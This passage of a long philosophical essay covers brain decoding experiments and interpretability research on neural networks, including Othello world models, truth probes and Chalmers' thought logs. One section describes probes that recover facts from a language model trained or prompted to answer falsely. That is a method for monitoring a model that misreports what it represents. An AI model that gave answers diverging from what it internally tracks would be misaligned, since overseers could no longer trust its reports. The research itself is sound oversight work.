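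Seven people listened to stories from two storytelling podcasts in the scanner. Training a decoder for one person took about 16 hours of recordings, according to Matuschak's notes on an early version of the paper. The researchers then played new stories. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, proposed several ways to continue the text produced so far. An encoding model predicted the brain activity that each continuation would cause in that listener. The program kept the few continuations whose predicted activity best matched the recording, then repeated the process.

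In one passage, the storyteller had no shoes or wallet and was crying, but was all right because they had some cigarettes. The decoder produced a passage about somebody crying in a car, without a purse or money for gas. Matuschak gives a word error rate of 92 to 94 per cent, which is terrible for a transcript, but he points out that the decoder was meant to capture the gist. People who read only the decoded text could answer nine of sixteen comprehension questions about a story.

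*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that recording one person for longer improved decoding more than adding people did. It also found that current decoders capture grammar better than meaning, and that sentences rich in meaning are harder to decode. Fluent output is therefore not a reliable sign of how much information the recording contained.

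### How much of the sentence comes from the brain

Suppose Ana's nephew has been playing in the kitchen, and Ana thinks sentence A, "There is gravel in the kettle". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the only other candidate is sentence B, "There is water in the kettle". The recorded brain activity is three times as likely if she is thinking A as if she is thinking B. But the language model was trained on text that includes a great deal about kettles, and it rates B as 20 times as likely as A. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining evidence with prior expectations, we multiply the odds for B, 20 to 1 by 1 to 3. This gives odds of 20 to 3 in favour of B, or a probability of 20/23.

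| What the decoder uses | Probability of A (gravel) | Probability of B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 3/4, or 75% | 1/4, or 25% |
| Language model only | 1/21, or about 5% | 20/21, or about 95% |
| Both | 3/23, or about 13% | 20/23, or about 87% |

The decoder prints B with probability 20/23 if it chooses sentences in proportion to their probabilities, and every time if it always chooses the likelier one. A reader who sees "There is water in the kettle" come out of a brain scanner will naturally think the sentence came from Ana's brain, although the recording was evidence against it.

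Rainey claims that output like this predicts content without reading it. In his view, the decoder only labels brain states, which is a sophisticated kind of pointing, and pointing can't capture meaning. Anyone who points at Clark Kent also points at Superman, but thinking of him as Clark Kent is different from thinking of him as Superman. Rainey adds that thoughts are connected by reasons. The storyteller was all right *because* of the cigarettes, while the decoder put crying and a lost purse together because such words often occur together in texts.

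He is right about the gravel. Nobody who prints B has read Ana's thought, and even if she had been thinking about water, the decoder would have printed the right sentence mostly because people usually put water in kettles. But the result depends on how strongly the recording favours one sentence. If it favoured A by 200 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 for A, and the decoder would probably print the sentence about gravel even though the language model gave it a low probability. People also combine evidence with expectation when they read a smudged letter, and we call it reading if only one word is illegible but guessing if they can make out only "Dear" and "love".

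Researchers can measure how much the recording contributes to the decoded text by comparing that text with several new stories, only one of which the person heard. The language model has no information about which story that was, so if the text matches the right story better than the others, the recording must be responsible. This comparison doesn't show which words in a particular sentence came from the recording, and the text doesn't mark them.

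*Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Because EEG is too noisy to give whole sentences, the system first recovers a few cues to the meaning and then reconstructs a sentence from them. If the cues were "mother", "train" and "late", the sentence might say that somebody's mother was late for her train or that her train was late, and the cues alone would not show which was right.

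Rainey's point about Superman is less convincing. If Ana doesn't know that the two men are the same person, she expects different things of each, so her brain activity probably differs depending on which way she thinks of him. A decoder might pick up that difference. Rainey is surely right that the decoder wouldn't understand it, but people could still learn from the output, just as sailors learn from a tide table when the water will rise. The loss of the cigarettes is a real failure that a more accurate decoder might have avoided.

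### Descriptions of remembered videos

Twelve years after the dream study, Horikawa (2025) tried in *Mind captioning* to separate the brain's contribution from the language model's. Horikawa recorded brain activity from six people while they watched more than two thousand short, silent videos. Online workers had written twenty captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and Horikawa trained a decoder to predict these numbers from the recordings.

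To produce text for a new recording, the program started from a placeholder with no meaning. In each of a hundred rounds, it replaced or added words that a second language model suggested, and kept the versions whose numbers best matched the ones decoded from the brain. Horikawa then checked whether the final description was closer to the captions of the right video than to those of 99 others. It was closer about half the time, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance.

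The participants also recalled videos with their eyes closed, after reading a short description as a prompt. The decoder had been trained only on recordings of people watching videos, yet for the best participants it picked out the recalled video from a hundred nearly 40 per cent of the time. Descriptions generated from brain activity while participants read the prompt were less accurate, and for most participants close to chance, which suggests that the decoder was not just responding to the prompt.

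The language models can't explain these scores, since they had no information about which video a person was watching, but they might explain why the descriptions were coherent. To test this, Horikawa scrambled the words of the captions before training. The system then produced scrambled descriptions, although its second language model was unchanged. He also rearranged the words of the finished descriptions, and they fitted the brain recordings less well. A description in which a bird eats a snake should therefore tell us more than the words "bird", "snake" and "eats" alone.

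But nearly all the videos showed ordinary events. Horikawa admits that he can't say whether the method would correctly describe a man biting a dog, or would describe a dog biting a man instead. He calls the output a translation shaped by the tools that produce it, not "a pure readout". This partly supports Rainey's view, but a translation can still be informative about the original.

### Silent speech

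Implanted electrodes record the activity of nearby nerve cells, and do so much faster than fMRI. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. All four had lost the ability to speak clearly or at all, three because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses people, and one because of a stroke.

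In one experiment, participants silently said seven short words to themselves while a decoder identified the words from brain recordings. Random guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. For one woman, the decoder identified 72.6 per cent of the words when she imagined the movements of speaking them, and 97.9 per cent when she tried to say them aloud. Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong, depending on the person. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words and two participants, the error rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

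These participants had been told to speak silently, but Kunz and colleagues also looked for silent speech that nobody had asked for. The same woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she remembered them, a decoder identified which of two arrows was in a given position with better than the 50 per cent accuracy expected by chance. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the three movements as a line drawing. The planned hand movements were similar across these tasks, so she had probably been repeating the directions to herself. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words than when she remembered them as a picture.

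In another task, two participants counted the shapes of a certain kind and colour in a grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. An ordinary language model could have produced this trend by itself, because "three" often follows "two", so the researchers used a model that contained only number words and treated each one independently of its neighbours.

Participants also thought freely about topics such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the decoded sentences because they did not know whether the sentences matched the participants' thoughts.

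### What would count as mind-reading

Rathkopf and colleagues propose four conditions:

1. Someone discerns mental content.
2. They do so from a prediction about some property of the experimental condition, such as which picture was on the screen.
3. During testing, the prediction doesn't rely on the participant intentionally producing conventional symbols, such as words.
4. The program that makes the prediction takes only neural data as input.

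The third condition explains why some unresponsive patients are communicating when they answer questions in a scanner. In the best-known cases, doctors ask a patient who can't move or speak to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking around the house for "no". The two kinds of imagery activate different parts of the brain. Suppose the doctor asks whether the patient has a brother, and he answers by imagining tennis. The scan may reveal what he is imagining, but tennis has nothing to do with brothers. The doctor learns about the brother because the two of them agreed on a code and the patient chose to use it. If they had agreed on the opposite code, the same scan would have meant "no". Rathkopf and colleagues make the same point about a proposed system for people with advanced ALS, who would count backwards from 100 for "yes" and picture a calm lake for "no".

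Their condition gives an odd result for silent speech. Under it, Kunz's participants rightly count as communicating when they silently speak a sentence for the decoder to print. But a person who silently counts shapes also produces words on purpose, though only for herself. If a machine picked up her counting without her consent, most people would call that mind-reading. Rathkopf and colleagues introduce the condition to exclude symbols that people use to transmit information. If it excludes only those, decoding her counting could qualify as mind-reading.

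In 2012, Frank Tong and Michael Pratte had set a higher standard for mind-reading. The decoded information had to be fundamentally private and subjective, and impossible to get just by glancing at what the participant was looking at. They called experiments like the one with faces and houses "brain reading" instead.

Rathkopf and colleagues reject both requirements. If the information were fundamentally private, no test could confirm that the decoder was right, and asking the participant would bring back conventional symbols. The requirement about the glance fails because a lucky guess is always possible. We could require only that a correct guess be improbable, but we have no way to decide how improbable it has to be. They also consider whether the label must come from the participant's own brain. Even if the brain contained sentences in Fodor's inner language, someone would have to translate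 them into English, and Quine's argument suggests that several translations could be equally defensible. They find no further condition that works, so they conclude that even telling faces from houses is mind-reading, though of the simplest kind.

Their reply about privacy is too quick, because checking a finished prediction against what someone says afterwards doesn't make the prediction depend on her words. The dream study checked its predictions this way. The lack of a precise threshold also doesn't rule out an important difference, since no precise moment divides evening from night. If Ana is looking at a picture of a house, an observer who can see the screen learns nothing new from a decoder that prints "house", and Ana may be thinking about something else, such as lunch.

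Rathkopf and colleagues can accept much of this, because they also compare experiments along four dimensions. One is granularity, or how finely a decoder distinguishes between possibilities, so picking one photograph from 1,000 is finer-grained than picking one from 500. They argue that thought can always be finer still. Someone who sees a chair may think that it is a chair, or a Barcelona chair, or a Barcelona chair that Mies van der Rohe designed in 1929.

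Generalisability is how much the test differs from the training. One study trained a decoder on blind people listening to sounds and tested it on sighted people, though with only four categories. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 723 people reading or listening in three languages, made with EEG or with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The system could decode words that were absent from its training set.

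Decoding faces and houses scores badly on the third dimension, independence from the stimulus. A decoder would score extremely well if it could name an obscure painter who came to mind while someone stared at a cross. A 2016 study by Jesse Rissman and colleagues falls in between. Participants wore cameras around their necks for three weeks and later looked at photographs in a scanner. The decoder could tell almost perfectly which photographs came from a participant's own camera, though nothing in the pictures themselves would have revealed that.

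The fourth dimension is how little the decoder relies on background knowledge. A fortune-teller who asks about somebody with a very common name hasn't read your mind just because you know such a person. Similarly, a decoder given a list of the cars in a film and their colours needs little brain data to identify a car as blue.

Rainey argues that a decoder with a language model breaks the fourth condition, because it relies on a large body of text as well as neural data. Rathkopf and colleagues seem to read the condition less strictly. They discuss a decoder with 1,705 labels that relied on a dictionary database, for example to avoid assigning "station wagon" a higher probability than "car". They say that this reliance makes the decoder less proficient, but not that it disqualifies it, and they accept that nobody can eliminate background knowledge. A language model supplies much more of it,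 so by their standards Tang's decoder should score badly on this dimension, though well on granularity.

### Information that the brain may not use

A decoder can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what a person is thinking. Rathkopf and colleagues discuss a 2015 example from Kendrick Kay and Thomas Naselaris. Suppose a decoder can tell from one area of the brain whether somebody is watching an action film or a romantic comedy. The area may be responding to movement, which action films may contain more of, so the decoder's success doesn't show that the area represents film genres.

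J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argue against the assumption that a pattern of brain activity represents whatever information researchers can decode from it. A decoder is outside the brain and can use any difference in the signal, whether or not the rest of the brain can. In Perkel and Bullock's locust, for example, the signals that encoded the position of its wings seemed not to affect the rhythm of its flight. Ritchie and colleagues want evidence that links what researchers decode to what the person or animal does.

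*Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* reports decoders that work for both pictures and captions. They did better than specialised decoders on captions and mental imagery, which suggests that the brain has a common code for what people see and what they read. But a reviewer, in comments published with the paper, pointed out that participants may have imagined scenes while reading, or silently described the pictures to themselves. Either habit could produce overlapping activity without a common code.

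Rathkopf and colleagues reply to Kay and Naselaris that someone can learn what a person is thinking without understanding how the brain works. That is true, and a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is in pain may not care what each brain area does. But Ana's observer wants to know what she is thinking, and a decoder attached to her optic nerves might list everything on the kitchen counter, including a spoon she never noticed, because it would pick up what was in front of her eyes rather than what she was thinking.

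The better experiments reduce this worry by keeping the stimulus the same while the person's thinking changes. For example, the signal from the woman who was shown arrows depended on whether she was remembering them in words. Tang and colleagues played two stories at once and asked participants to attend to only one, and the decoded text was closer to that story.

### Whether people can resist

Tang and colleagues also asked participants to try to disrupt the decoding. When participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder did much worse at recovering the story they heard. Decoders trained on one person also failed when used on someone else.

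The first result shows that people can protect their thoughts about a story by thinking about something else. But participants who were busy naming animals may hardly have been following the story, so the result doesn't show that the decoder missed thoughts they were having. If it had printed the names of the animals, it would have been reading the participants' thoughts correctly. This defence also requires people to know that someone is recording them, and they can't keep it up all day.

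The second result has already changed. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on other people and transferred them to a new person. Everyone heard the same stories or watched the same films, so the researchers could match the activity in two brains at each moment and learn to convert one person's patterns into another's. Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, tested whether this would work without any language recordings from the new person, because many people who have trouble producing language also have trouble understanding it. Even when they matched the brains using only silent films, the decoded words were related in meaning to what the person was hearing. The new person must still lie motionless in a scanner and watch the films, but no longer has to listen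 to stories for many hours.

Implants need other safeguards, because silent speech resembles a weaker version of attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech, but it also decoded some silent speech. They largely prevented this by adding silent speech to the training data and labelling it as silence. For a device meant to decode silent speech, they added a password that the user thinks to switch it on. In 98.75 per cent of cases, the system correctly detected whether she had used the password.

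### Where the labels come from

In every one of these experiments, researchers had to train the computer on brain recordings labeled with what the participants were seeing, hearing or thinking. For Tang and Haxby, the labels came from the stories and pictures they presented. Kunz's participants silently said the words on a screen, so the labels came from the instructions. The dream researchers used participants' reports. A decoder transferred from one person to another doesn't need labels from the new person, but it still depends on labels from other people.

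Labels also limit what a decoder can output. Horikawa asked the people who wrote his captions to describe what was visible and leave out their emotional reactions, and the decoded descriptions rarely mention emotions. If a video of a dog running across a lawn frightened a participant, the system would probably describe the scene without mentioning the fear. A decoder can still be more reliable than some of its labels, because a participant whose attention wandered during one story will usually have followed the others, and the errors partly cancel out.

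These experiments are strong evidence that differences in what people see, remember and silently say correspond to differences in brain activity that an outsider can detect. This is a problem for Gilead's view that no laws could connect a particular mind with a particular brain, because the patterns are regular enough for a decoder to work on new sentences and videos, and to some extent on new people.

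The experiments don't show that a brain-only observer could do the same, because the researchers always start with facts from outside the brain, such as which story was playing and what its words mean in English. They are like somebody who finds a hundred of the family's notes beside the kettle, with translations of ninety, and works out the other ten. The experiments also can't settle the disputes about rabbits and quus. If a listener hears the word "rabbit", the researchers label the recording "rabbit", and replacing that label everywhere with "undetached rabbit parts" wouldn't change any score. A decoder trained on English speakers from Earth would also print "water" for Twin Ana.

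## Testing what a trained network's states represent

Researchers studying a trained neural network avoid most of the obstacles that brain researchers face. Anyone with a copy can record every activation, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. They can run the same input again, or change one number and see what else changes. If poor access were all that stopped Ana's observer from reading her thoughts, networks should be easy to read.

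### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood. The machine was the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor with 3,510 transistors. A simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

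Engineers explain such a chip at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to this kind of explanation.

They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who saw only the test results might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

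Other methods also found patterns that meant little. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct connection with it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections, but when the chip ran Pitfall, the test missed the obvious influence of one store of numbers on others. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real parts of the machine, but nobody could work out the cycle of fetching, decoding and adding from them.

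The transistors determine what the chip computes, and an engineer can work it out from them, so the methods failed even though the answer was in the data. Jonas and Kording think someone who had already guessed the right structure could test it fairly easily. They recorded only the first moments of each game, and they warn that brains are very different from processors. Even so, their results are a good reason to doubt that an observer could read Ana's brain just by collecting more data.

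### An Othello board inside a network

Researchers who study neural networks usually guess what a network represents and then test the guess. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

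Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from millions of random legal games of Othello. The network received only sixty arbitrary labels, one for each square where a player can move, and had to predict a legal next move. It was given no information about the rules, the board or the two colours. Its top prediction was illegal in 93 per cent of cases before training and in 0.01 per cent afterwards. It did almost as well when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so it can't just have memorised games.

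The researchers then tested whether the state of the board could be predicted from the network's activations, using small classifiers called probes. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer (black, white or empty) and picks the answer with the highest total. These probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, only slightly better than similar probes on an untrained network. A more complex probe, with its own layer of units, got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network, but more than 25 per cent wrong on an untrained one. The untrained network is a useful comparison because a flexible enough probe might calculate the board from traces of the moves in the activations, even if the network itself had not.

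The network might still not use this information about the board, as the locust in Perkel and Bullock's example seemed not to use the signals about its wings. To test this, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation, adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network continue. If it relied on the information, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 mistakes by that standard, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on altered boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have been in its training data.

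### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encoded the board more simply than the first probes had suggested. Li and colleagues had probed for the colour of each disc. But the network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the next move depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had reached only about 75 per cent.

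A little algebra shows why a linear probe could succeed with the labels "mine" and "yours" but fail with "black" and "white". Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number t, which is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. A linear probe for "black" needs weights a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these shows that c must be positive. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c must also be negative. No weights can meet all four conditions, whereas a probe for "mine" only has to read m.

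The new vocabulary also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 mistakes. They could erase a disc the same way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

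An observer who used only linear probes and looked only for black and white pieces would have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". But the more complex probe was not wrong about the colours, and interventions based on it worked about as well. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white" and back. The new vocabulary is better mainly because it makes the network's activity simpler to describe, and even which description is simpler may depend on the concepts one starts with. In another example from Nanda and colleagues, a network computes gravity, and one of its units holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call that a complicated code for distance or a simple code for distance squared, the quantity in Newton's formula.

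The board representation also explains only part of how the network chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network had often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few empty squares are left. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably combines several methods.

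### Who lives where

A list of what is on each square can describe a board, but the meaning of a text also depends on how the things it mentions are related. Detecting "Ana", "Rui", "Portugal" and "Peru" in a language model's activations does not yet show who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover whole propositions.

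Feng and colleagues first used linear probes to identify the names, countries, jobs and foods that a text mentions. To pair them, they relied on an earlier finding that the activations for a name are roughly the sum of two parts, one for the name itself and one that acts as a tag linking it to related items. If the text places Ana in Portugal, "Ana" and "Portugal" have matching tags. When the researchers swapped the tags of two names, the model answered questions as if the people had swapped countries. The tags took up about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activations.

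Feng and colleagues trained the probes on stock sentences and tested them on texts that each stated six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts from 97 per cent of the texts made of stock sentences, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of the same stories in Spanish. Asking the model direct questions worked better, recovering all six from 100, 93 and 40 per cent. But when the stock texts began with "Always answer the opposite", direct questions recovered all six facts from only 7 per cent of them, while the probes recovered all six from 98 per cent. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It then gave no right answers, but the probes still recovered many of the facts, though all six from only 9 per cent of the texts.

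The model seems to keep the facts apart from its answers, much as a person playing a game of opposites still knows where Ana lives. But the probes work out the relation from the type of word, so they would probably take "Ana has never been to Peru" to mean that Ana lives in Peru. They also recover what the text states, which the model may not believe, just as a reader can keep track of where the characters in a novel live without believing any of it. Chalmers points out that it matters greatly whether an AI system believes that members of some group are often refused loans or has that as a goal. These probes cannot tell the belief from the goal, so they would not be enough for what he calls thought logging, a running record of all of a system's important attitudes.

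Feng and colleagues hoped that others would extend their method to facts that change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to study texts in which objects move between seven boxes. At the last word, the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The model may instead work out what is in a box when a question requires it. If so, an observer would not find a complete representation of the boxes inside the model, even if it usually answered correctly.

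Such tests need careful scoring. If each object in a text is in one of seven boxes, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is right six times out of seven, or about 86 per cent of the time.

There is also some dispute about the tags. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) gives a different account of how a model connects people with facts about them. It reports more reliable results than Feng and colleagues' method in a test where a text might say, against the stereotype, that a nurse is a man.

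### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on philosophy to set out three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

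A probe tests only the first criterion, whether a state carries information, and information is easy to find. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a person's heart rate carries information about their anxiety, though few people would call it a thought about anxiety. Some apparent information is accidental. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between a network's activations and whatever a researcher is looking for increases with the network's size. An intervention tests the second criterion, whether the network uses the information, because changing activations it doesn't use should not affect its output.

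The third criterion is needed because information alone does not allow for error, as the gin in the kettle showed for Dretske's theory. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip everything she sees. She reaches to the left for a cup that is on her right, so her visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is. Yet her brain activity carries as much information about the cup's position as before, because each position still produces its own pattern. We can identify the mistake only from how she uses the pattern.

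The Othello network meets all three criteria fairly well. After an intervention, it predicts moves that are illegal on the real board but legal on the altered one, as we would expect if it had the position wrong. Sometimes a probe disagrees with the real board when nobody has intervened, more often late in the game. It is then harder to tell whether the probe has misread the network or the network has lost track of a disc. If the predicted moves fit the board that the probe reports, the mistake is probably the network's.

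*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but drops the third. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper objects that neither can do so on its own. That is true, since Ana can be right about what is in the kettle and still spill it. But Harding needs only the weaker claim that error must be possible. Without the possibility of error, it is hard to see what it would mean for the network to represent the board correctly.

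### Truth and the word "not"

Representing a board is not the same as believing something about it. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for saying that a language model has a belief. The internal state should be accurate, meaning mostly right about subjects the model has learned. It should be coherent, so that the model does not accept both a sentence and its negation. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects, such as cities and animals. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

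A year earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence it was processing was true. The probes had done well on sentences about subjects that were not in their training data. On sentences containing "not", they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

One likely reason is that nearly all the training sentences were affirmative. An affirmative sentence such as "Paris is in France" is true if the two things it links belong together and false if they don't. Suppose the activations encode both whether a sentence is true and whether the things it links belong together, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose also that training has produced a probe that adds the number for truth to twice the number for belonging together, and predicts "true" if the total is positive.

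| Sentence | True | Links things that belong together | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 | True (right) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 | False (right) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 | True (wrong) |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | False (wrong) |

The probe makes no errors on the first two sentences, and a training set of only affirmative sentences would not reveal the problem. The frog's case is similar, because flies, food and small dark things usually occur together in its pond.

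Later work suggests that the fault was in the probes, not the models. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that several language models encode truth along one direction in their activations, while a second direction carries a signal that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained on sentences with and without "not" can isolate the first direction. In large enough models, researchers have also made the model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along a similar direction, which is evidence that the model uses that direction.

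This partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But true sentences are usually also ones that most people believe and that an encyclopedia would print. To find out which of these properties a model tracks, an observer has to test it on sentences that have some of them but not others, such as popular mistakes. Some other property will always fit every sentence tested so far, though most candidates soon become as contrived as quus.

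### Several explanations of one network

So far the observer has tested one guess at a time. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked how many different explanations would pass the tests. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks had so few parts that a computer could go through the possible explanations systematically.

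Researchers commonly use two strategies to explain what a trained network computes. In the first, they find a part of the network that can do the whole task by itself and then work out what each unit in it does. In the second, they start with an algorithm, look for places in the network that match its steps, and use interventions to check the match. In tests, neither strategy gave a single answer. Several parts of the same network could do the task, and each could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted one network, and a single algorithm could fit it in different places.

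Such ties can arise in a network with two inner units. One unit turns on if at least one input is on, and the other turns on if both are.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | Off | Off |
| Exactly one on | On | Off | On |
| Both on | On | On | Off |

The last step could be "the first unit is on and the second is off", or it could be "the two units differ". Both rules fit every row. They disagree only when the first unit is off and the second is on, and no input produces that combination. A researcher can force the units into that state and observe the output, whereas nobody could test Ana on the sums she never attempted. But someone may object that what a network does in a state it never enters on its own is irrelevant to what it normally computes.

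In another 2025 paper, Denis Sutter and colleagues studied the second strategy. Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a map that translates activations into the algorithm's steps and back. Researchers generally use linear maps, but the definition of a match does not require them to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the maps can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

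They also showed this with untrained language models. The task was to complete sentences like "After Ana and Rui filled the kettle, Rui handed a cup to", where the answer is "Ana". A model with random weights cannot do this, but with a flexible enough map, it passed every test for using an algorithm that does. This is possible because the map can identify the input sentence from the activations, compute the answer itself, and write back activations that produce the desired output. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running a word processor under some description of its molecules.

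### Whether simplicity settles it

These results resemble the arguments of Quine and Putnam, in which a clever enough reinterpretation fits all the evidence. But Méloux and Sutter study which computation a network carries out, whereas Quine wrote about what words mean. Some of the rival explanations are also compatible with each other. "At least one but not both" and "neither both nor none" describe the same condition, just as readings on Davidson's two temperature scales can describe the same temperature.

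*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop looking for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and the best description depends on what they want to explain. This advice is sensible for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't help when two explanations at the same level predict different results from an intervention, because then at least one of them is wrong.

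A more direct reply is that explanations should be simple and should work in new cases. A map that only stores the right answers should fail on sentences with unfamiliar names. Feng and colleagues' tags did work in new cases, since the researchers found them in texts about two people and could then use them to swap facts in texts about three. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about what a network computes are best approached through prediction and generalisation of this kind.

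Sutter and colleagues answer that nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Kripke's objection to relying on simplicity applies here too. But a preference for linear maps has a basis in how networks work. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so the next layer can directly use any information that a linear probe can read. If a map needs a huge calculation to read something from the activations, the rest of the network may be unable to extract it. Lewis had to appeal to natural properties to rule out strange interpretations, but here the network's construction rules out many of them. Some remain, because the later layers can together do fairly complicated calculations, so the Othello network could have used "black" and "white" too.

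Even a unique account of the computation would not settle what the network's states are about. The rules of Othello stay the same when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. Suppose an observer has only the network, with its sixty labels in no particular order. She may work out which labels stand for neighbouring squares and which discs belong to whom. But if she takes a state to be about the square C4, someone else can take it to be about F5, where C4 lands after the rotation, and reassign every other square in the same way. Both readings are equally simple, and no intervention could show which is right. To find out, she would have to learn how Li and colleagues numbered the squares when they prepared the training data.

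## Turning a network's internal activity into sentences

A probe, like those for the squares of the Othello board, can find only what somebody has decided to look for. Chalmers proposes a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes, which would also include contents that nobody had expected. A chess program's log might begin with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

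A complete log may be impossible, since a system, like a person, may have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests that a log could cover only occurrent attitudes (those active at the time), or only the most important ones. He would also like it to link each attitude to the earlier ones that were the system's reasons for it. The observer would learn nearly everything she wants to know from a log like this for Ana.

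A list of active concepts is much easier to produce, but it isn't enough to show what a system is thinking. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding "don't" to the list wouldn't always help. If "kill", "don't", "humans" and "rats" were all active, an observer still couldn't tell whether the instruction was to kill rats and spare humans or to kill humans and spare rats. Even an observer who knew the whole proposition couldn't tell from it whether the system believed it, wanted it to be true or was only supposing it.

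### Splitting activity into labelled features

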